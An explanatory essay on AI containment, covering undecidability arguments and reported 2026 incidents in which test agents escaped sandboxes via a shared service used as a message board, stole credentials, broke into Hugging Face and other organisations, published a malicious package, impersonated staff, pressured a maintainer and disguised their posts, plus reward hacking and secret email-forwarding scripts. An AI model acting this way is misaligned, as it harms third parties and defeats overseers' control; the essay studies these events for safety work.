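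Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply by assuming that a superintelligence can imitate any program. If it might run any program as part of its work, predicting its behavior means predicting the behavior of every program. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Also, an AI that can run any program won't necessarily do so. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program by hand, but people choose what to work on for reasons, which makes them partly predictable.

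How well this answer works depends on how the AI is designed. Developers now sell coding agents that routinely write and run new programs. A neural network's parameters are also much harder to reason about than code an engineer wrote to be checked. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences, and regards this as a great potential source of risk.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They propose building AI from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring that it always reach a final state. The halting problem then does not arise, because the designers know in advance that the system will stop. Someone would still have to define alignment precisely, and developers do not build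 today's large language models this way.

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived. They base this on Rice's theorem of 1953, which they describe as covering any property that some programs have and others lack. That description is too broad, because the theorem covers only properties of what a program computes. Being under 100 lines long, for example, is a property that some programs have and others lack, but anyone can check it by counting the lines. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent, contained or moral. The proof about harm does not need Rice's theorem, since it shows directly that a program able to decide harm could also solve the halting problem.

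### Finite machines and time limits

Turing's proof is about idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a fixed amount of memory and so a finite number of possible states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever. In principle, a checker could run it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more than 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, so the check could take far too long to be practical.

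Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point with the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. For any one size, some method can identify it, but no single method works for all sizes, and the methods have to become more complicated without limit as the programs get larger.

Setting a time limit is more practical. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever do harm, but a checker can determine whether a program will do harm in its first million steps by simulating them. The developer can stop the real program after those steps and check again. The simulation takes about as much compute as the run itself, so the monitoring overhead would be around 100 per cent. The simulation would also need an accurate model of how people and other machines would react to the program's actions, which is much harder to provide than the extra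 compute.

### What a cautious checker would refuse

The theorem does not apply to a checker that may reject any program it cannot prove safe. For example, a waterworks could run a program only if a checker proves within a minute that the program will never open the chlorine valve.

| Program | Would it open the valve? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Displays the water pressure and stops | No | Accepted, since it contains no valve command |
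| Counts to 100, then opens the valve | Yes | Refused |
| Opens the valve if 2 + 2 = 5 | No | Accepted, since the condition is plainly false |
| Opens the valve on finding an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes | Nobody knows | Refused |
| Runs whatever a contractor uploads | Probably not | Refused |
| A neural network that can send any command | Nobody knows | Refused |
| The same network behind a relay that drops every valve command | No | Accepted, since only the relay needs checking |

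As long as its proofs are sound, this checker never lets a harmful program through, and its only mistakes are refusing harmless ones. A checker that refused everything would be just as safe and much easier to write. An algorithm can therefore be perfectly safe, but the theorem shows that it can't be so without refusing some harmless programs. Many compilers similarly reject some code that would have run correctly.

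Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this helps with a superintelligence. Engineers do prove some programs safe, such as those that schedule trains, but only by restricting the programs and their inputs. A system meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors and the whole world as its input. The manager of a waterworks can point to the dangerous valve, but nobody can list every way of hurting people in the world at large. Even if some systems can be proved safe, the theorem implies that a developer who insists on proof will have to reject others that would have done only good.

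### Isolation without prediction

The relay at the waterworks functions without any prediction of what the network will do. Web browsers use the same principle. They run code from strangers in a sandbox with no free access to the user's files, without first working out whether the code is malicious.

The third step of the proof assumes that T is harmless while it has no connection to the world. If an isolated program could still hurt people, HaltHarm might do harm even when T never halted, so harm would no longer show that T had halted. In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues start from a best case in which a superintelligence is perfectly contained and experts test it in isolation. They then ask whether the experts could ever be sure that it was safe to release. Their theorem therefore concerns the decision to release a superintelligence and does not settle how well isolation would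 hold it.

Containment can also fail for reasons unrelated to undecidability. People who read an AI's answers may fall for its manipulation, and real sandboxes have faults. OpenAI's agents broke out of one in 2026. The proof still rules out a general test that could guarantee a system will be harmless after its release. Alfonseca and colleagues note that Yampolskiy had already concluded in 2012 that people should never let an AI out of its box.

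Similar arguments continue to appear. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* combines Turing's result with Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in ways that nobody can predict. That may be so, but a roof keeps out rain that nobody could forecast a month earlier, so it takes a further argument to show that an unpredictable AI can't be contained.

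### Yampolskiy on full control

Yampolskiy's broader case in *On Controllability of AI* draws on many fields and does not depend on a single theorem. He asks how people could stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to their own. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it works out what the passenger probably wants and might continue to the next service station. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what would be best for the passenger in the long run. Each successive kind of control may leave the passenger better off, but gives them less say in where the car goes.

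Yampolskiy borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible". One is a proof from stated axioms, and the other is "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the first sense, which is difficult because the axioms would have to describe every superintelligence that anyone might build. Yudkowsky, who is not an optimist, makes this objection in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He argues that calling a friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, so a single counterexample would refute it.

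Yampolskiy defends his focus on the worst case partly by arguing that people will eventually face a self-improving superintelligence and will get only one chance to control it. But whether they face one is partly up to them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which urges extreme caution about creating agents more intelligent than people, notes that humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower such agents. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute even denies that self-transforming agents have any natural role in using AI to improve AI.

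A superintelligence might also have reason to restrain itself. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) points out that an AI that switched on a more powerful AI would face the same control problem as its makers. Under the paper's assumptions, it would not switch on a successor that could take all its resources, but it would use a research system it was sure it could control. If control is impossible in principle, a self-interested machine has a reason not to start the process that Yampolskiy fears.

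His most consequential claim is that with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". If this were true, imperfect containment would be nearly worthless. But cutting the chance of extinction by even one percentage point would save tens of millions of lives on average.

### Aguirre on speed and adversaries

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes a more concrete case in his 2025 essay *Control Inversion*. He argues that a tool gives its owner power, but a sufficiently intelligent and autonomous AI will "more and more absorb power" (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*). Aguirre says people control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down.

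He compares the people in charge of a superintelligence to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the boss sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Even perfectly loyal staff cannot wait that long for every decision, so they find ways around the boss and take over more and more of the management. The analogy therefore applies even to an aligned AI. Clark, who works at Anthropic, calls it "quite persuasive".

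The comparison leaves out some things a slow boss can do. A bank can require a director's signature on every large payment, and then no such payment goes out without one, however fast the clerks work. A system's speed lets it get around an overseer only when it is free to act without approval. Requiring approval does slow work down, since a boss who takes one minute to decide keeps the staff waiting for 50 minutes of their own time. Aguirre expects competition to push companies into removing such delays. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns companies' incentives rather than what a slow overseer can do. The boss could also hire assistants who work at the company's speed. For AI, this would mean using other AI systems as monitors, and people would then have to work out whether they could trust the monitors.

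Aguirre also argues that control puts people in conflict with an entity that is faster, more strategic and more capable, and that people would lose no matter what constraints were in place at the start. This seems too strong, because the starting position matters even against a more skilled opponent. A chess program that beats every grandmaster will still lose if it starts with only a king. Nobody knows how large an advantage people would need against a superintelligence.

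Aguirre allows that a technical route to control might exist. Developers would have to prove each system safe and extend its abilities gradually, with extreme care, which would mean reversing most of their present priorities. His claim is therefore more about where current development leads than about what is possible. He also supports limits on AI development. Earlier the same year, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) called for preventing the development of superintelligence, partly by limiting compute.

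### Safety measures that could make failure worse

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that safety measures can work for a while, but argue that this temporary success makes the eventual failure worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further and might die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be kinder to refuse.

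1. An AI system will certainly fail at some point. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful the system is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so the system is likely to be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on the first premise. Suppose that a system's power doubles every year, and that the damage from a failure doubles with it. Without safety measures, the system fails after two years and does 4 units of damage. With them, it fails after five years and does 32 units. But if the measures could prevent failure altogether, they would reduce the expected damage if their chance of doing so were above 87.5 per cent.

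Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can ever become reliable enough, because every measure depends somewhere on fallible people and devices. Safety also needs precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage almost at random. Even if AI helped people improve safety as fast as the danger grew, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough for disaster. They compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger, so that the longer Luthor takes to gain a brief advantage, the worse the disaster will be. These are good reasons to expect failures at some point, but they don't show that failure is certain for every system people might choose to build.

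The argument also covers only the first failure. If the developers of the unguarded system carry on after its accident and then suffer the five-year failure too, the total damage is 36 units without safety measures and 32 with them. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but is plainly right. They reply that later AI disasters are not certain, as the terrorist's attacks are, and that an early one might make people more careful. Yet they also call it "somewhat naive" to expect even a severe failure to end all climbing, and a mild one seems still less likely to do so. Developers also keep their chips and models after an accident, whereas a fallen climber has to start again from the ground.

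Some safety measures resemble chalk less than others. Cappelen and colleagues grant that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. Isolation can work like the handles if it reduces what a failing system can reach, and limiting capabilities is like keeping the climber close to the ground. The argument is strongest against measures that reassure investors and so speed up the development of more powerful systems. They suggest that, if the argument is right, governments might ban some AI research or restrict hardware. People who think safety work wastes compute are unlikely to want either.

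### Systems of today's ability

The undecidability theorem applies to present AI just as it applies to the software on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs on connected machines without proof that they are safe, and are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. The researchers doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence that could adapt its behaviour. Developers can measure how often a particular safeguard in a present system fails and what happens when it does. The misconfiguration behind OpenAI's September 2026 breach, for example, was a fault that engineers could find and repair.

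Aguirre's argument applies better to current systems, because some of its premises are already partly true. AI agents can act faster than people can review their work, and Clark notes that problems Aguirre and others long warned of, including reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task), now appear in deployed systems. But neither Aguirre nor Yampolskiy can say how much more capable a system would have to become before a given safeguard stopped working, which is also why estimates of the overall danger vary widely. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who argue that AI is easy to control, put the risk of extinction at about 1 per cent, according to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, whose author is much more pessimistic.

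Alfonseca and colleagues expect even the best practical checker to have a small error rate, and a small rate can matter at the scale AI is used today. If a checker misjudges one action in a million and a company's agents take ten million actions a day, it will make about ten mistakes a day. That might be acceptable for agents that can only edit files in a sandbox, where someone can undo the damage, but not for agents with access to a hospital's drug pumps.

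## The 2026 escapes from test environments

Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, but developers already rely on isolation when they test existing systems. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a long task by itself. Most of the cases happened in cybersecurity tests, in which an agent tries to break into a practice target. Testers usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests to measure the model's full ability. They then depend on the test environment to keep the agent away from real targets.

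### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through a shared internal service. In its August technical report, OpenAI traces the escape to that service.

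The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the shared service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the message board again, but those on call advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

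| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents get back onto the internet through a different flaw |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them on the message board |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports a breach |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affects its data |
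| 19 | An alert about unusual activity on its own systems leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI connects the breach with its agents |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face was therefore the first to notice the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents nine days after it began. The connection emerged when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

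METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. It produced a 91-page analysis with Redwood Research, another independent research group, at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the build-up in May and June.

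The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets such as access keys. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The agents were looking for answers to the test. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported.

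OpenAI did not run its misalignment monitors, which are AI systems that check an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, during this evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated them on internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered riskier. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate when it already understood the attack, and in June staff had investigated an alert and let the test continue.

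### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

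In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, where Claude used stolen credentials to get further in. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

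At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept describing the internet as part of the simulation in its written reasoning. In September it partly withdrew that judgement, after rerunning the Mythos 5 case from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude's written reasoning had not justified such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

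Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems during another test in which someone had left the connection open. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incident of similar severity.

### AISI's 122 runs

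AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so its case was not an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations in ways the test did not allow. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and shut down every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

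The set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox that separated it from AISI's own systems.

### Meta, Google's Gemini and later cases

In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) uses the companies' own disclosures to count five cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left test environments and reached real organisations. Cross dates the cases to July and August, but those months better match when the cases were disclosed than when they happened, since Anthropic's earliest was in January.

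In the Google case, an outside research company, Trajectory Labs, was studying in October how agents using a Google model respond to an impossible task. It told the agents to obtain the official answers to problems supposedly from a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems did not exist, and the agents were repeatedly instructed never to give up. About 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website on 20 October, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account of the two organisations' reports. They looked for administrators' credentials, and some impersonated Epoch's staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised that it was a copy and returned to the live site.

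Epoch dealt with the agents partly by diverting them to a test page and a message line to its staff, which received 36,411 requests and 487 messages respectively over three hours. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently. Few ordinary users would repeatedly order an agent to continue with an impossible task, so the case shows how a model responds to extreme instructions. Still, nobody had told the agents to hack a website or pretend to be employees.

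OpenAI had another escape in September, when a model in training used the DNS misconfiguration described earlier to contact an outside chatbot. On 18 November it disclosed a different kind of incident, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

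### Why a small rate matters at scale

Three incidents in about 141,000 runs is a rate of roughly one in 47,000. Even a rate this low matters because developers run tests in enormous numbers. If every run had that same chance of an incident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one incident in 100,000 further runs would be 1 − (1 − 3/141,000)^100,000, or about 88 per cent.

The runs are not independent, however. When someone leaves a connection open, every run in that environment is exposed at once, and four of Anthropic's six runs went wrong in the same way against the same company. Agents can also affect one another. At OpenAI they shared credentials and tools, and at AISI later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Shared faults make incidents rarer but larger than the simple calculation suggests. If 100,000 runs all use one environment,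 and there is a 5 per cent chance that its connection is open, the chance of an escape is no more than 5 per cent, but hundreds of agents may get out together if it is open.

The runs also involve different models and tasks, and most of Anthropic's did not have the faults that led to its incidents. The safeguards around a model also matter. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it used the set-up and instructions that ChatGPT customers get.

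The result also depends heavily on what one counts. Counting each of the six runs instead of the three incidents raises the 88 per cent to nearly 99. Dividing the four known incidents by all 481 million transcripts lowers it to less than a tenth of one per cent, although in many of those transcripts nobody asked Claude to attack anything.

For similar reasons, nobody can rank the testers by their rates, even though AISI's agents overstepped in about 8 per cent of runs, almost 4,000 times Anthropic's rate of incidents.

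| Tester | Internet access | What the count covers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents found a way through | Agents that joined one attack | About 700 of 1,200 |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake in the runs that went wrong | Organisations that Claude broke into | 3 in 141,006 runs |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Runs with any unsanctioned action, successful or not | 10 of 122 |

Anthropic counted successful break-ins, whereas the most serious attempts in AISI's test failed, so AISI's total might be much lower under Anthropic's definition. AISI also read a small set of runs closely, while Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed a case. Comparing models within AISI's test is more reliable, though the numbers are small. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models overstepped in none of their 44 runs.

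### Faults to repair or a warning about stronger models

One reading of these incidents is that people made ordinary mistakes that engineers can correct. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The same partner built all four environments, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the matter as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. OpenAI's decisions also helped its agents, since the company gave them a shared set of credentials and kept the test running after an alert. In all of these cases, the agents got out through a connection that people had left in place, and none crossed a true air gap.

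The competing view is that isolation becomes less effective as models improve. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the July attack as a "significant loss of control" and thinks similar events could occur in financial markets. The best evidence for this view comes from comparing older and newer models in the same situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on a public website. Earlier models had also tried to post there but gave up when the sandbox stopped them, which is partly why the sandbox had seemed adequate.

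The speed of the second escape in July also counts against a purely mechanical explanation. OpenAI had just rebuilt the shared service and closed the routes it knew about, but agents found another within about two days. Engineers can repair a flaw once they know of it, but a developer that learns of flaws only when agents use them will always make the repair after the flaw has been exploited.

It is less clear whether newer models are more likely to misbehave. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways about 30 per cent of the time. The trend at OpenAI seems to be the opposite. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's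 *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulations may not predict behaviour on the real internet, but the difference between the companies suggests that training matters as well as ability.

A model that tries to escape less often can still escape more often if it is more skilled. Suppose an older model tries to leave its sandbox in 80 per cent of runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, so it escapes in 8 per cent of runs. A newer model that tries in 30 per cent of runs but succeeds half the time escapes in 15 per cent. Isolation holds over time only if better alignment and better engineering together reduce escapes faster than growing skill increases them, and nobody has yet published measurements of all three.

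The two readings are compatible, and the companies have moved towards accepting both. OpenAI concluded that the July incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Training had contributed to the behaviour, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. In one exercise, an agent that was meant to recreate a piece of software broke into the system where the original was stored and copied it, and the scoring system rewarded it. Repairing only the sandbox would leave a model that had learned to look for security holes.

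### What changed afterwards

After July, OpenAI first added more barriers by requiring risky code to run in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from the real one) with two independent layers of network controls around it. A single failure should then no longer let an agent out. The work took substantial engineering effort and delayed research, and it did not prevent the September breach. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

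OpenAI's models had no internet connection when training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI announced the policy on 23 October, and Campbell (2026) reported it that day in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Anthropic had taken the same step earlier that month, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*.

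Agents become more capable by practising on the web, so going offline deprives them of useful practice. OpenAI therefore built them an imitation web, with its own search index, copies of web pages and a message board. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The attacks exposed several flaws, which OpenAI fixed, though it does not claim to have removed the danger entirely. OpenAI calls this testing "high-compute", so isolating agents this way takes more computing power than simply disconnecting them.

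In November OpenAI added Control Room, a central switch for research jobs. A model needs the switch's permission to keep producing output, and output stops within 35 seconds of an order to end the job. The models also stop if the switch itself fails (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Control Room would have shortened the July incident only if someone had given the order. The attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it during that time.

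AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Anthropic has set security requirements for the partners that test its unreleased models. It has also given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but they still control much of what those evaluators can see, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Outsiders therefore have limited ways to check whether the new barriers work as described.

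The offline rule covers only models in training. OpenAI repeated it in its statement of 18 November, along with the warning against relying on sandboxing alone. Once its staff start using a model in their own work, they may connect it to the wider internet and the company's chat and code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the statement. At that stage OpenAI relies more on alignment, safeguards built into the system and live monitoring.

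## Filtering what a model learns and says

Customers want models that can reach the outside world, so isolation mostly ends when a developer releases a model. Limits on its capabilities can still apply after release if developers filter its training data or its conversations. Researchers have measured the overhead of both approaches, mostly in experiments on knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons.

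### Leaving dangerous material out of training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer can keep a model ignorant of one subject without making it worse at others. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some using all the text and others using a filtered version. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used a public test about related but harmless biology, such as which methods laboratories use to modify viruses.

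The filter has two steps. A program first searches each document for specialist terms such as "pathogen". This text search needs no AI chips, and it cleared about 92 per cent of the documents. A small language model then checks whether each remaining document is about the unwanted subject or is, say, an ordinary biology text. Running the small model took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the FLOP used to train the main model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second step and dropped every document the search had flagged, which removed 8.42 per cent of the main training set.

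On the harder form of the test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens about it, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid one of those later safeguards but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

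Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers placed a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models did well. A model with a search engine could therefore look up what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine directly, so the model might add little. A second safeguard, which disrupts a trained model's handling of the subject, stopped the models from using the passages. But no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and supplied passages at once.

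Filtering seems to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine, again as a harmless substitute, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a news report could lose a sentence about a disease and keep the rest. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The 7,000-fold difference measures how little medicine the model learned, not how much compute the filter used, which was a small fraction of the training compute. The filtered model was slightly worse at biology, the neighbouring subject, but not noticeably worse at anything else.

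### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filters flag some harmless text and miss some hazardous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98 per cent of the hazardous text, but when it does, more than half of what it flags is harmless. The documents a filter misses are also a problem, because large models may learn a lot from a few examples.

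Shilov and colleagues train the model on all the text but control which part of the network stores knowledge of an unwanted subject. They reserve a small part of the network for that subject, and text labeled as being about it changes only the reserved part. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of what the model learned about the subject. Documents that were missed in labeling do less damage than under ordinary filtering, because the network has already started to handle the subject in the reserved part.

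The researchers tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Its general performance fell by about as much as if they had trained it with 5 per cent less compute, although their introduction gives the figure as 6 per cent. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of retraining, the same as for a strictly filtered model, compared with only 13 million for a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. The results are encouraging, but the model was tiny by commercial standards.

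A developer might also want to give a vaccine laboratory the full model and everyone else a restricted one. Ordinary filtering would require training a separate model for each kind of customer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead attach a small module to the network for each sensitive field and switch the modules on or off for each customer. In their main experiment, the fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced the equivalent of five filtered models, using a fifth of the compute needed to train them separately. The modules increased the number of parameters in use by up to 10 per cent in the layers that contained them.

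Switching off a module doesn't remove all of a small model's ability in a subject. In a test where only half the training data had labels, a model with 800 million parameters was still as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. Ordinary filtering did worse, leaving the model as good as one 85 per cent of the way through. When all the data had labels, the removal became more thorough as the models grew, up to the largest size tested, 5 billion parameters. It is unknown whether this trend continues in the much larger models that companies sell.

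### Screening questions and answers

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and check its conversations. Anthropic's system uses classifiers, which are smaller AI models that label text as allowed or forbidden. They learn from examples that another model generates from a written list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the original version, one classifier checked what the user asked and another checked the answer while the main model was writing it. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design.

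*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this protection added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the main model, even after Anthropic had switched to a smaller model for the classifiers. The system also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's researchers later acknowledged that the extra compute and refusals had limited the system's usefulness in practice.

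A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a system that uses much less computing power. They first used a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It catches more than one that reads the answer alone, but it needed about 50 per cent more computing power than the original pair of classifiers. They then reduced the computing power needed in three ways.

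They based the classifier on a newer model and ran it more efficiently, which by itself cut its compute to a third. They also added a lighter classifier, which uses about a third as much compute, to check every conversation and pass on only the most suspicious tenth. If the full check takes 3 units of compute and the lighter one takes 1, the average conversation takes 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units instead of 3. The lighter classifier can be oversensitive because the conversations it flags get a second check, not a refusal. Together, the two changes cut the system's compute by a factor of 5.4.

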